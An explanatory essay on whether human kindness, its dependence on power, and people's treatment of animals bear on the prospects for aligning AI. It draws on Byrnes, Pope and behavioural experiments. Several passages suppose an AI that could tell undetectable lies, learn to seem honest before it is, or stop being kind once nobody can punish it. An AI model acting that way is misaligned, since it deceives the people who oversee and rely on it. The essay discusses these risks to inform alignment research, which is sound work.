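Behaviour would count as a failure only if it were both common and ruinous, but a society in which everyone behaved ruinously would not survive to be observed. Even *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* acknowledges that its reasoning may be partly circular. People find human conduct nice partly because they are human, and if humans build an AI that kills everyone, they will turn out to have been misaligned all along.

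One reply is that brain research can provide evidence as well as behaviour. It might identify what the innate reward system favours, and researchers could then check separately whether adults come to value it. This would avoid the circularity, but nobody can yet derive a list of intended values from studying the brain. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes another independent standard, defining human values through a scientific theory of why people have them. This definition would have to avoid treating evolution's effects as people's goals, the confusion that Tooby and Cosmides criticised.

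Optimists also point out that people rarely pretend to be kind until they are 25 and then turn on their families. Critics reply that almost nobody could gain enormous power by doing this, and that some of the few people who had the opportunity took it.

A simpler solution is to set the standard before looking at the behaviour, and to judge an act by whether it benefits or harms another person, which does not depend on how common the act is. By that standard the human record contains clear failures, some of them common, such as the foundling hospitals where most babies died. The critics suggest looking at what people do when they expect no consequences, and guess that people are not reliably good then. In Kananga, players who could cheat undetected still gave away about two-thirds of what the rules required, and few pocketed banknotes. Most people in such tests cheat somewhat, but less than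 they could, though the sums are small.

### Whether kindness depends on equal power

People can usually retaliate against those who treat them badly, stop helping them or warn others. If people are kind mainly for that reason, an AI that nobody could punish would have no reason to be kind. A related argument is that fairness works as insurance. A strong, healthy person may support rules that protect the weak because they could fall ill and need that protection themselves, but a sufficiently powerful AI might never expect to need it.

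Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) is the fullest recent treatment. It proposes that the human brain has an "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when others think well of them. This reward also works when they only imagine an observer, so they also feel pride in living up to their own standards. Byrnes thinks chatbots trained on human writing show something similar to a degree, but that AI trained mainly by rewards would lack it unless programmers deliberately added it, and that nobody yet knows how to do so.

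In Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), a pessimist and an optimist debate whether such a drive would survive extreme power. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught. A superintelligent AI could devise lies that nobody could detect, so it would have no reason to picture this. The optimist answers that people also want to look good in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they can manipulate. Byrnes feels ashamed of lying even when the other person would not mind, yet readily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that pride in one's virtues can survive a great imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions.

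Several findings about humans support the optimist. People were more likely to return wallets that held more money, and believers in a punitive god gave more to distant fellow believers when no human could catch them cheating. In the dictator game, players gave money to people who had no power over them. A comment on Byrnes's *Social drives 1* cites a survey in Afghanistan in which 65 per cent of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy who had killed someone close to them, and 31 per cent said they would not. The question was hypothetical, but the enemy it described was helpless.

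Another common reply is the example of parents, who have almost complete power over their babies and mostly use it to look after them. But kin selection explains much of that care, and an AI would not be related to anyone. Adoptive parents are a better example, though they have chosen the child and live under laws that protect it.

Experiments that vary power are less encouraging. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some players leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total, and they did so more when they had more followers or more freedom to choose. More honest people behaved better at first, but power changed their behavior too. The diplomats in New York also broke more parking rules the longer they had immunity. Pride evidently restrains people even when they don't fear punishment, but this restraint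 can weaken. No experiment has given people nearly as much power as alignment researchers have in mind.

The desire for approval also restrains people only if those they admire disapprove of harm. In Milgram's experiments, volunteers may have shocked a stranger because they didn't want to disappoint the experimenter. Byrnes therefore wants programmers to choose whose approval an AI seeks, but he worries that an AI rewarded for approval would learn to seem honest before it actually was.

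### The treatment of animals

People have had great power over other animals for thousands of years. A participant in the discussion of *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* pointed out that humans are consistently nice to one another but much less nice to weaker creatures, and that few people are vegan. A machine with humanlike kindness might treat humans as most humans treat ants. The data support this objection, since people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and only about 1 per cent of Americans told Gallup in 2023 that they were vegan.

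Disapproval of eating meat reduces the behaviour less than one might expect. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) found that 60 per cent of the ethics professors they surveyed considered it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not detectably fewer than the 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy.

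Defenders of the human example reply that some people do care deeply about animals, so a mind can value creatures far weaker than itself. Developers also need to build only one such mind, not a whole civilisation of them. Pope puts the difficulty in terms of selection. Choosing the kindest of n people takes

log₂ n

bits of selection, where each bit halves the field. The kindest person in 1,000 is about 10 bits from a random one, and the kindest in a billion about 30. He finds it telling that so little selection makes such a difference.

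The formula applies only if someone can recognise the kindest person. If scores on a kindness test correlated at 0.3 with real kindness, the top scorer among 1,000 people would on average be only about 1 standard deviation kinder than the mean, and about one person in six is kinder than that. Tests may track kindness even less well, as the Tsimane's choices in economic games did. Pope accepts that developers may have to select for imperfect signs of kindness.

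Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving, which allow them to feel sympathy for other humans and some appealing animals. Whether they sympathize with anything else often depends on learning, so someone may start to care about bees because friends do. People can also avoid sympathy when it would be unpleasant. A meat-eater, for example, may avoid thinking about slaughterhouses. Byrnes proposes tuning an AI to care specifically about people, so that animals would benefit through people's concern for them.

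Children's judgements suggest that culture narrows concern for animals as well as widening it. Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked children aged 5 to 9 and adults whom to save in imaginary emergencies. Almost all the adults would save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs over one person. The children had no power over real animals and gave up nothing by their answers. But if adults learn much of their indifference, evolved sympathy for the weak does not by itself explain how people treat animals.
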